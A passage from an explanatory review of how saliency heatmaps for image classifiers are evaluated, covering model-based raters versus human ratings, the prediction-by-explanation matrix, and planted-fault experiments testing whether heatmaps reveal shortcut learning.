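Even a model that reproduced the annotators' ratings perfectly would reveal little about faithfulness, because their Q1 ratings were as weakly related to the faithfulness scores as their trust ratings were. Kazmierczak and colleagues also used the PASTA score to pick the best heatmap for each image from several methods. The selected heatmaps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the methods together. They take this as evidence that a researcher can please people without sacrificing faithfulness. But choosing by a score unrelated to faithfulness would also leave the average roughly unchanged.

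Another of their experiments is more revealing. RISE normally gives each random mask a weight that depends on the explained model's score for the class when the mask is in place. The researchers mixed in the PASTA score:

$$w = \lambda S_{\mathrm{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)S_{\mathrm{class}}$$

With λ = 0, this is ordinary RISE. Giving the PASTA score a modest weight made some heatmaps look slightly more precise. With λ = 1, the explained model's class score has no influence, and the procedure searches only for a heatmap that the automatic rater scores highly. These heatmaps highlighted new areas and left out others that ordinary RISE had shown. The researchers also noticed that the PASTA score tends to be higher for large heatmaps, so the rater seems to have learned the human preference for maps that cover too much.

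An automatic rater is riskier as a training target than as a measuring tool. A developer who tunes a heatmap method to score well will also exploit the rater's mistakes. The usual check against people won't detect this, because it uses heatmaps from before the tuning. The developer would have to collect new human ratings of the tuned heatmaps and measure their faithfulness separately.

### Newer raters on other material

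GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash are small models from 2024, and current models are much more capable. Studies of newer models as raters suggest that they can sometimes match human agreement, but those studies did not use heatmaps.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, studied models that generate images. They altered a model's internal features and asked three annotators a fixed question about each original image and its altered version. Qwen3.6, a vision-language model from 2026, answered the same questions. The figures are shares of identical answers, without a correction for chance:

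| What the raters judged | Qwen3.6 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cat had disappeared | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Whether a cat had appeared or disappeared | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Which meaning of an ambiguous word the image showed | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Whether an object had moved | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a baseball bat was still recognisable | 0.49 | 0.79 |

On four of the five tasks, the model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On the fifth, annotators no longer recognised 114 stick-like objects as baseball bats, but the model called 53 of them clear bats. As a result, one alteration had a success rate of 87.5% when people judged it but only 37.5% when the model did. A similar error would matter for heatmaps, because a masked picture often shows only a fragment of an object, and a rater that knows the label may recognise the object too readily.

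*STRIVE* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 agreed with people about how believable written sentences were about as much as people agreed with each other (kappa 0.530 and 0.529, respectively). When raters judged from text alone how distinctive various professions would look, kappa between people was only 0.277 on one measure. The model's agreement with people was close to that figure too, but *STRIVE* still treats the measure as unvalidated, because people who agree so little with each other are a poor standard for a model.

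Other model raters agree with people less than people agree with each other. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated written explanations of answers about images. For each explanation, GPT-4o generated yes-or-no questions about the visual details it mentioned and checked them against the image. On 100 examples, kappa was 0.68 between two experts, but 0.51 and 0.49 between each expert and the automatic score. One expert was an author of the paper and the other did not know the work, yet they agreed with the automatic score about equally. This is some evidence that ratings by authors need not distort the result much, although the comparison involves only two people.

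*XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match in subject. It used a language model to rate the output of LIME, SHAP and three other explanation methods, mostly for models trained on tables of data. The language model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with human ratings. Faithfulness was one of the eight qualities it rated, but it received only the explanation and some context, such as the prediction and the type of model being explained. It could not test what the explained model had used to make its prediction, so its faithfulness rating can only describe how faithful an explanation seems.

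### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

A researcher who only wants to know which of two heatmap methods people prefer may not need accurate scores. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, argue that an automatic rater can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong, much as two badly calibrated thermometers can agree on which of two rooms is warmer. Let μ<sub>i</sub> and μ<sub>j</sub> be the average human scores for two methods, and ε<sub>i</sub> and ε<sub>j</sub> the rater's average errors on them. The ranking is certain to survive if:

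$$|\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

On ResNet-50, PASTA's annotators gave FullGrad an average of 3.50 on Q1 and Grad-CAM 3.22, a difference of 0.28. If an automatic rater scored both methods half a point too low, FullGrad would still rank higher. But if it scored FullGrad 0.1 too low and Grad-CAM 0.2 too high, the averages would be 3.40 and 3.42, and Grad-CAM would rank higher. Many heatmap methods have human averages this close together, so a small bias towards one method's style could change the ranking.

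Kenny and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the participants in five earlier studies with 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. In one of these studies, 70 healthcare professionals had used one of three kinds of explanation to improve a model's training data. For 12 of the 14 models, the ranking of the three explanations correlated positively with the human ranking, but the confidence interval was entirely above zero for only five. With three explanations to rank, a random order has a positive correlation half the time. The researchers note that the differences in the human results were small in this study, which is when their condition is most likely to fail.

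A developer who wants to use a model to rank heatmap methods should therefore collect human ratings for every method and check whether the model's errors differ between methods. Nguyen and colleagues' test can't show whether their own model raters' errors differ in this way, because all 200 images had Grad-CAM heatmaps.

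## Crossing correct and wrong predictions with good and bad heatmaps

An automatic rater scores each heatmap separately, but a developer with thousands of images needs a summary. Nguyen and colleagues choose a passing score, call every heatmap good or bad accordingly, and combine this with whether the explained model's prediction was correct. The result is the prediction-by-explanation matrix, shown here with the names they give its cells:

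| | Good heatmap | Bad heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | Correct | Misunderstood object |
| Wrong prediction | Attend to wrong object | Lack of understanding |

Nguyen and colleagues use "misunderstood object" to mean that the model predicted the right label without relying on the object. "Attend to wrong object" means that the model focused on something other than the labelled object. "Lack of understanding" means that the model hasn't learned enough for the task.

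These names imply that every bad heatmap is the model's fault. But a heatmap method can misrepresent a sound model, and a rater can misjudge a good heatmap, especially since Nguyen and colleagues' raters agree only moderately with people. A large "misunderstood object" cell is therefore a reason to inspect its images before drawing conclusions about the model.

People can also fill in the matrix. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version for models that sorted photographs of people into men and women. For each of 750 heatmaps, three annotators judged whether the highlighted area contained enough detail to classify the person and whether it contained anything unrelated, such as a bicycle. A heatmap was "reasonable" only if the area contained enough detail and nothing unrelated, as decided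 by majority vote.

### Choosing the passing score

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and a rater scores the heatmaps from 0 to 5. Many heatmaps cover the object and some background, which is a 3 on Nguyen and colleagues' scale.

| Passing score | Correct, good heatmap | Correct, bad heatmap | Wrong, good heatmap | Wrong, bad heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
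| 4 | 35 | 45 | 4 | 16 |

Raising the passing score from 3 to 4 increases the share of correct predictions with a bad heatmap from 19% to 56%, even though the model and its heatmaps don't change. Nguyen and colleagues don't state which passing score they used.

The wording of the question can matter just as much. Gao and colleagues trained one network to match regions that people had marked. After training, 739 of its 750 heatmaps contained enough detail to decide, but 706 also contained something unrelated, so only 44 counted as reasonable. If the annotators had been asked only about sufficient detail, nearly every heatmap would have passed. The average IoU with the marked regions rose from 0.19 to 0.29, so a matrix based on IoU would have improved even though the annotators' matrix got worse.

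### Choosing the label

A rater can judge a heatmap against the label the model predicted or against the true label. These labels are the same for correct predictions, so the choice matters only for wrong ones.

Boggust and colleagues show a photograph labeled "moped" that ResNet-50 classified as "church". The heatmap highlights a church in the background. This heatmap is good if judged against "church", which puts the image in "attend to wrong object", but bad if judged against "moped", which puts it in "lack of understanding".

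Nguyen and colleagues show their rater the predicted label, which suits the question of whether the heatmap makes sense of the model's answer. But this also lets the rater's own recognition of the object influence the score. If the model had answered "church" because of something about the moped, a faithful heatmap would highlight the moped. The rater would see a moped, notice that the label is "church", and probably give a low score. Some images may therefore be in the "lack of understanding" cell because the rater spotted a wrong label, even though the heatmap was accurate.

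Judging against the true label avoids this problem, but the church heatmap then counts as bad even though it explains the mistake well. Researchers should state which label they used, and nobody should compare the bottom rows of matrices based on different labels.

### The published figures

Nguyen and colleagues filled in the matrix for four image classifiers, using Grad-CAM heatmaps. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests they used 200 images per model. The last two columns can be calculated from the other four.

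| Model | Correct, high score | Correct, low score | Wrong, high score | Wrong, low score | Accuracy | Low-scored share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 65.0% | 4.5% | 17.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 6.5% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 75.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 89.0% | 15.7% |
| MaxViT-T | 68.0% | 23.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 91.0% | 25.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 67.0% | 28.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 95.5% | 29.8% |

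ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt gave a correct prediction with a good heatmap on nearly the same share of images. But 30% of ConvNeXt's correct predictions had a low-scoring heatmap (28.5 of 95.5 percentage points), compared with 6.5% of ResNet-18's (4.5 of 69.5). With 200 images per model, this gap is much too large to be due to chance.

At face value, ConvNeXt is right for the wrong reasons far more often. Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about classifiers in general, comparing them with four segmentation models, which label every pixel. Only 5% to 8% of the segmentation models' correct predictions had low-scoring heatmaps. But ResNet-18 also falls within that range, so the contrast holds only for the other three classifiers.

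One reason to compare the shares for ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt cautiously is that they cover different images. ConvNeXt correctly classified many images that ResNet-18 got wrong, and if those images are harder, with small or partly hidden objects, any network's heatmaps might score worse on them. ResNet-18's heatmaps scored low on 6.5% of the images it got right and 43% of those it got wrong. If ConvNeXt had been right wherever ResNet-18 was, and its heatmaps had scored low at the same rates on those two groups of images, 16% of its correct predictions would have had a low-scoring heatmap. The harder images could therefore account for roughly two fifths of the gap between the two shares. Across the four models, the low-scored share rises with accuracy, which fits this explanation.

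### A worse model or an unsuitable heatmap method?

Grad-CAM may also simply suit ResNet-18 better than ConvNeXt. Morrison, Mehra and Perer, in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, tested how much the choice of method matters. They compared heatmaps for four networks with regions that people had marked in 100 photographs, using Grad-CAM and XRAI, a gradient-based method that scores whole regions. Two of the networks, Swin and CaiT, are transformers. The average IoU scores were:

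| Heatmap method | Swin | CaiT | ResNet-101 | EfficientNet-B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.264 | 0.101 | 0.216 | 0.189 |
| XRAI | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.197 | 0.221 |

Swin ranked first with Grad-CAM and last with XRAI. The networks and photographs were the same, so a low score can reflect the heatmap method as well as the network.

Gao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They applied their matrix to a ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM heatmaps and to a ResNet-50 with an extra branch that produces its own heatmaps. The networks had similar accuracy, at 82.1% and 81.2%, but 50% of the first network's correct predictions had unreasonable heatmaps (310 of 616), compared with 76% of the second's (462 of 609). The annotators probably didn't cause this difference, because another model rated in both rounds had 104 such images in one round and 108 in the other. But the extra branch changes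 the network as well as the heatmap, so this comparison can't separate their effects as clearly as Morrison and colleagues' can.

The same problem affects faithfulness scores. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. In their deletion check, where a lower score means a more faithful heatmap, a vision transformer with attention rollout scored 0.211, and the other three networks with Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525. With RISE, all four networks scored about 0.1, so most of the apparent difference between them came from the heatmap methods. The ranking also reversed when they erased pixels by blurring them instead of setting them to zero.

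Yasuki and Taki (2024), in *CAM Back Again*, examined class activation maps, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, on photographs of birds. ConvNeXt's maps tended to cover the whole bird and spread somewhat beyond it. Yasuki and Taki attribute this to noisy feature maps, which probably blur the edges of the heatmap.

This probably doesn't fully explain ConvNeXt's low scores, because a map that covers the object and some background should get a 3, which would fail only if the passing score were 4 or more. The published averages make that unlikely. ConvNeXt's average score was 3.00, and 69.5% of its heatmaps passed. If those had all scored at least 4, they would have contributed at least 2.78 to the average, leaving at most 0.22 for the heatmaps that failed.

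Nguyen and colleagues' figures therefore don't show that ConvNeXt is a worse model. A better test would score all four networks with a second heatmap method, such as RISE, on images that every network classified correctly. If ConvNeXt still had the most low-scoring heatmaps, the network itself would be the more likely cause.

### Whether a bad heatmap warns of a wrong prediction

The matrix can also be read by column, to see how often the model is right when its heatmap is good and when it is bad. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the answer depends on the model:

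| Model | Accuracy with a high-scoring heatmap | Accuracy with a low-scoring heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79% | 26% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 91% | 78% |
| MaxViT-T | 91% | 90% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 96% | 93% |

A low heatmap score is a strong sign that ResNet-18's prediction is wrong, but it is almost useless for spotting wrong predictions by MaxViT and ConvNeXt. The ResNet-18 result may be partly due to the rater noticing that the predicted label was wrong.

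Chapagai and colleagues used a chest-concentration score on X-rays that doesn't involve a rater, so no one could recognise the disease and correct the label. They tested whether this score adds anything to the network's confidence across 303,768 decisions per model. At the training hospital, they fitted a formula to predict which decisions were correct, with and without the heatmap score. Both versions included the network's confidence and whether its answer stayed the same when the image was slightly altered.

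The heatmap score had a small negative weight in the formula fitted to the convolutional network's positive findings, because more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital. This relation was reversed in Hanoi, so adding the heatmap score made the formula worse there. Chapagai and colleagues measured how well each formula separated correct from wrong findings on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 from adding the heatmap score, for either network at any site.

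They also tried a simpler rule, which was to keep only half of the convolutional network's positive findings. In Hanoi, 56.6% of all its positive findings were false alarms. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

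The relation can also weaken when developers train a model to produce better-looking heatmaps. Gao and colleagues continued training their ResNet-50 with a penalty for heatmaps that differed from regions an annotator had drawn, and then had people judge the new heatmaps on 750 test images:

| ResNet-50 | Correct, reasonable | Correct, unreasonable | Wrong, reasonable | Wrong, unreasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
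| Without the penalty | 306 | 310 | 33 | 101 |
| With the penalty | 518 | 104 | 94 | 34 |

Accuracy hardly changed after the training, rising from 82.1% to 82.9%, while the share of reasonable heatmaps rose from 45% to 82%. But accuracy on predictions with a reasonable heatmap fell from 90% to 85%, so a user who trusted those predictions would have been wrong more often than before. Accuracy on predictions with an unreasonable heatmap stayed at 75%.

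Gao and colleagues interpret the shift as a reduction in the model's bias. They may be right, but the matrix can't show this, because the model could have learned to produce better heatmaps while still using the background. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes this argument for brain scans. A classifier can use evidence both inside and outside a tumour, so a heatmap that concentrates more on the tumour doesn't show that those pixels influence the output most.

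### The red-dot experiment

To test whether the matrix reveals faulty models, researchers need models with known faults. They can create one by deliberately giving a model a defect, called a *planted fault*. Nguyen and colleagues trained 31 models to tell cats from dogs. Some learned from ordinary photographs. For the others, every cat photograph had a red dot in the top right corner, so a model could identify cats by the dot alone.

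For each model, the researchers took 20 images from the training set and filled in the matrix. The averages were:

| Training | Correct, high score | Correct, low score | Wrong, high score | Wrong, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 71.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Cats with a red dot | 50.5% | 47.1% | 2.4% | 0% |

Accuracy on these images was 100% for the ordinary models and 97.6% for the red-dot models, so it would not have revealed the problem, but the heatmap scores did differ. Nguyen and colleagues added up each model's wrong predictions and low heatmap scores, and this combined share averaged 28.7% for the ordinary models and 49.5% for the red-dot models. They report a correlation of −0.70 between the share and the type of training. The minus sign depends only on which type they coded as the higher number. They interpret the result as meaning that a larger share makes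 a planted fault more likely.

This is good evidence that the two groups differ on average. It is much weaker evidence about any single model, because 20 images are very few. For an ordinary model with a true rate of 28.7%, the standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.287 \times 0.713}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

The measured rate will often be off by 10 percentage points, and about one time in twenty by 20 or more. The difference between the two groups is only 21 points.

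The rate of 28.7% also means many false alarms. In a typical set of 20 images, a model with no planted fault has about six correct predictions in the "misunderstood object" cell. A developer who treated any such image as a sign of a fault would reject almost every model.

A cutoff works better, such as rejecting a model when at least 8 of its 20 images have a wrong prediction or a low score. If every model in a group has the same true rate of such images and the images are independent, this cutoff rejects 19% of ordinary models and misses 14% of red-dot models. It seems useful when faults are common, but if only one model in twenty has the fault, about four out of five rejected models will be sound.

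Testing more images per model would raise the correlation. If the two groups were about the same size and the models within each group had identical true rates, sampling error alone would lower the correlation to about 0.70, the figure that Nguyen and colleagues report. With 100 images per model, it would rise to about 0.91. Real models will differ within each group, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

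Nguyen and colleagues also don't report whether the red-dot models relied on the dot. They could have checked by removing the dot from the cat photographs and measuring how far accuracy fell. A model that used only the dot would have classified all the training images correctly, yet the red-dot models got 2.4% wrong. Some of them may have used the animal as well, in which case a high score for their heatmaps would be right. Without this check, readers can't tell how many of the high scores were failures by Grad-CAM or the rater.

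The ordinary models' share of correct predictions with low-scoring heatmaps, 28.7%, is almost the same as ConvNeXt's 30%. The images and tasks were different, but a share of this size does occur in models without a planted fault.

### Eight patterns instead of four

A single bad-heatmap category combines very different cases. A heatmap that highlights a dog's face, one that highlights a tram and its tracks, and one that highlights only a helmet could all fail, although only the helmet is an obvious cause for concern. Boggust and colleagues separate such cases by using precision, recall and IoU with the region of the true label. Their eight patterns form a finer version of the matrix, with four for correct predictions and four for wrong ones:

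| Overlap with the labelled object | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | **Human aligned:** the heatmap covers almost the whole box around a trailer truck | **Confuser:** the heatmap covers a moped, but the model answers "motor scooter" |
| High precision, low recall | **Sufficient subset:** the heatmap covers only a tractor's tyre | **Insufficient subset:** the label is "shopping cart", but the heatmap covers the faces of two dogs in the cart and the model answers "whippet" |
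| High recall, low precision | **Context dependent:** the heatmap covers a streetcar and the tracks | **Context confusion:** the heatmap covers a trailer truck and the field beside it, and the model answers "harvester" |
| Low IoU | **Sufficient context:** the heatmap covers a helmet instead of the snowmobile | **Distractor:** the label is "moped", but the heatmap covers a church and the model answers "church" |

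The patterns suggest different follow-up work. If many "context dependent" images contain tracks, it would be worth testing the model on streetcars without visible tracks. A large number of "sufficient subset" images might be harmless, or it might mean that the model will fail when the tyre is hidden.

Three of the four examples of wrong predictions result largely from problems with the dataset. The whippets and the church really are in the photographs, and a moped is easy to confuse with a motor scooter. Boggust and colleagues note that ambiguous labels and images with several objects are known problems in ImageNet. A developer should therefore check the labels before trying to fix the model.

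The patterns can overlap because IoU is never higher than precision or recall. If a heatmap lies entirely inside the object but covers only a fifth of it, precision is 1, recall is 0.2 and IoU is 0.2. With a correct prediction, this heatmap fits "sufficient subset", but it also fits "sufficient context" if 0.2 counts as a low IoU. A researcher could avoid this overlap by reserving "low IoU" for heatmaps that barely touch the object.

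What counts as a high or low score also depends on the heatmap method and the highlighting threshold. Grad-CAM's continuous regions often score higher than the scattered pixels of plain gradient maps. Boggust and colleagues therefore advise choosing cutoffs from the observed scores and comparing scores only when they come from the same method and threshold rule. Morrison and colleagues' results suggest the same caution when comparing scores between networks.

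Boggust and colleagues also built a tool for investigating suspicious images. The user marks any region of an image, and the tool finds the classes whose heatmaps overlap most with it. When someone marked a man's hat, the closest classes were "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Marking a hand gave "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", which are things people often hold or touch in photographs. Someone worried about the snowmobile classifier could mark helmets in other photographs and see whether "snowmobile" appears. The result would still depend on the heatmap method, because the tool uses heatmaps to find the classes.

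### A dermatologist and a researcher try the patterns

Boggust and colleagues tried their system with two people. One, a dermatologist, spent 30 minutes examining a model that classified photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. The model had a balanced accuracy of 0.822, which is the average of its accuracy on malignant and benign lesions. The researchers showed the dermatologist examples of each pattern, with LIME heatmaps and outlines of the lesions, and asked open-ended questions about the model.

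The "human aligned" images increased the dermatologist's trust. The "context dependent" images, where the heatmap also covered surrounding skin, were more interesting than worrying, because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion. Perhaps the model had detected changes that doctors miss. But in many "sufficient context" and "distractor" images, the heatmap covered skin away from the lesion or artefacts in the photograph. These artefacts occurred only in benign images, so a model could use them to get the right answer in this dataset and then fail in a clinic. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many such images there were.

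That may have been the right decision, but the study can't confirm it because nobody removed the artefacts to test whether the predictions changed. The verdict therefore depends on LIME being accurate. The patterns also require a lot of interpretation. Highlighted skin outside the lesion seemed to the dermatologist like a possible discovery in some images and a defect in others.

The other participant was a machine learning researcher who had helped develop Sufficient Input Subsets, a method that finds a small set of words from which a model can still make its prediction. The researcher examined the method's results on beer reviews for 45 minutes. The model predicted each reviewer's rating of the beer's appearance, and people had marked the sentences about appearance.

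Most of the selected words were in the marked sentences. The researcher found this reassuring, but it shows only that the selection was plausible. The "sufficient subset" pattern also revealed predictions based on the single word "beautiful", which the researcher thought should not be enough to distinguish appearance from other qualities of a beer. In the "sufficient context" reviews, the researcher found incomplete or incorrect human marks that they had not noticed in their original analysis. This last finding is the most reliable because anyone can check it by reading the reviews, even if the method is not faithful.

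Both sessions show that the patterns can lead someone to notice real or possible problems, but not how often this happens. Even if the tool impressed only half of all dermatologists, it would have an even chance of impressing the one who tried it. Neither participant did the same task without the patterns under comparable conditions, and the researcher compared the session with memories of earlier work. Boggust and colleagues suggest that the dermatologist might have missed the problem when looking at randomly chosen images. To test this, they would need to give one group of dermatologists the patterns and another group random images, using some models with planted faults and some without, and count how many models each group judged correctly.

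## Testing whether heatmap scores expose a faulty model

To count how often a heatmap score leads to the right verdict on a model, researchers need models whose faults they already know. The red-dot experiment went part of the way, but it did not confirm that its models relied on the dot. A complete test has four steps:

1. Plant the fault. Add a cue to the training images of one class, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of young children, and train a model on them. Train another model without the link between cue and class.
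2. Confirm that the first model relies on the cue and the second does not.
3. Score the heatmaps of both models in the same way.
4. Repeat with many models and count. A faulty model that the score flags is a hit, and a sound model that it flags is a false alarm.

For the second step, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a "spurious score". Adebayo and colleagues start with images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class linked to it. They add the cue to each image, and the score is the share that switch to that class. Suppose the tag is linked to "pre-puberty", and a model gives 200 untagged hand X-rays some other label. If adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They call a model faulty if its score is above 0.85, and normal if its score stays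 below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

A control model can have hidden problems. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes an audit that alters images instead of using heatmaps. Its first test failed because the control classifiers were confounded, meaning they had learned from something other than the intended target. The audit also gave significant results for some of 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which could not have learned about melanoma. One sound model is therefore too few to establish what a normal score is.

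### A coloured square and a smile

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) average two familiar scores, IoU with a reference region and the pointing game hit rate, over whole test sets. They propose reporting these averages alongside accuracy, so that a developer can spot a model that is right for the wrong reasons without first guessing which cue it relies on.

The first test used small images of handwritten digits, with a coloured square in the top left corner. In one version of the training data, each digit had its own square colour, such as red for 0 and orange for 1. In the other, the colours were random. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on each version, made plain gradient heatmaps, and used the digit as the reference region.

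| | Sound model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, colours matched to digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy, random colours | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Top pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Average IoU with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Top pixel on the square | 0% | 93.7% |

The accuracy with random colours confirms the fault, and both heatmap scores separate the models clearly. A model that used only colour would have been right about 10% of the time with random colours. The faulty model reached 46.1%, so it must also have used the shape of the digit, even though the top pixel of its heatmap was almost never on the digit. The pointing game can show which cue dominates a heatmap, but not how much the model uses the others.

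In the second, harder test, the researchers trained two ResNet-50 networks to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities with black or blond hair. They trained the faulty model on photographs in which black hair went with smiling, and blond hair with not smiling, by 100 to 1, and the sound model on a balanced set. The reference region was the mouth, and the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM.

| | Sound model | Faulty model |
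|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, test photographs with a 10-to-1 hair bias | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy, balanced test photographs | 92.4% | 66.2% |
| Lowest accuracy in any group of hair colour and expression | 90.8% | 15.0% |
| Top pixel on the mouth | 26.3% | 0% |
| Average IoU with the mouth | 0.175 | 0.005 |

The faulty model again scores lower, but the sound model's top pixel misses the mouth in almost three quarters of the photographs. Bang and colleagues point out that cheeks and eyes are also good evidence of a smile. They then trained three more models on balanced photographs and compared the heatmaps with several parts of the face:

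| Model | Accuracy | Top pixel on the mouth | On the nose | On the hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 0.2% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.2% |

Model B learned from balanced photographs, but its score for the mouth is practically the same as the faulty model's. A developer who rejected models with low mouth scores would probably reject both, and rejecting B would be a false alarm. Scoring the hair directly would be a better test, but the developer would have to suspect hair first. This weakens the claim that nobody needs to guess the cue.

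Bang and colleagues also computed the scores for 195 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They used plain gradients for all of them and Grad-CAM for the 150 with convolutional layers. Average IoU with the labelled boxes ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, probably in part because their plain-gradient maps are blocky and rectangular. IoU and the pointing game ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.902, so using both adds little information about which model is better.

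Some accurate models had low scores, and some models with high scores were less accurate. The scores also didn't predict how well a model's features transferred to CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, when a simple classifier learned from one example of each class. Bang and colleagues suggest that these images may be too simple for the difference to matter, since most contain a single object. Nobody had planted faults in the 195 models, so this part of the study can't show whether the low-scoring ones were faulty.

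### Four kinds of fault

A misleading cue is only one way for a model to go wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested four kinds of fault, mostly with a small convolutional network that told birds from dogs:

| Fault | How the researchers created it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Background shortcut | Every bird on a sky background, every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
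| Wrong training labels | 10% of the labels flipped | Heatmaps for mislabelled images looked the same as with the right label |
| Erased learning | A trained network's weights replaced by random numbers, starting at the top layer | Guided Backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar images | Pictures of clothing given to networks trained on other things | Heatmaps often looked normal, but ranked the pixels very differently |

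The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures visual likeness and is 1 for identical pictures. For mislabelled images, the heatmaps produced with the right and the wrong training label had an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. For images of clothing, the plain gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on digits had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001. Someone looking at these two maps could easily miss a difference that a program would detect.

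The network with the background shortcut classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, which confirmed the fault. The researchers compared 15 heatmap methods with an ideal map that highlights the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, both variants of the gradient method, scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, but that map was partly based on each method's own heatmap for the empty background, so a high score may only mean that the method is consistent with itself.

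To see whether people would notice the faults, the researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and the heatmaps, and rated from one to five how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
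|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting the model with an erased top layer and the model tested on unfamiliar breeds. For the model that relied on the background, most said the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model.

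Heatmaps are most needed for faults of this last kind, because the predictions can look fine. The results suggest that heatmaps made people doubt the model without convincing them it was faulty. Everyone saw both heatmaps and predictions, so the study can't show how much the heatmaps added. People can often check predictions about dogs themselves, and they may rely more on heatmaps when they can't check the predictions.

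### Faults that nobody suspects

A developer usually doesn't know which fault to look for. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues (a hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They used four heatmap methods and checked the models' reliance on these cues with the spurious score.

For images that contained the tag, they compared each heatmap with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A useful method should match this map when the model is faulty, but not when it is sound. The average SSIM values were:

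| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, sound | Knees, faulty | Knees, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps of faulty models usually matched the tag better than those of sound models, but often by very little. For dogs, the plain gradient maps matched it better when the model was sound. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods highlight the tag even when the model ignores it. The size of the SSIM scores is hard to interpret because areas that are blank in both pictures also raise the score, but the small gaps between faulty and sound models are a problem however the scores are interpreted.

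The researchers also looked at images without the tag, which may be all a developer has. On these, the SSIM between the faulty model's heatmaps and the sound model's was 0.32 to 0.42 for the first three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They take this as evidence that the heatmaps would not alert anyone. This seems too strong for the first three methods, because by the researchers' own rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity. The heatmaps did change, but a developer without a sound model to compare against would not know that, and might not recognise the change as a fault. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

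With the blurred background, all four methods struggled even when the researchers knew what to look for.

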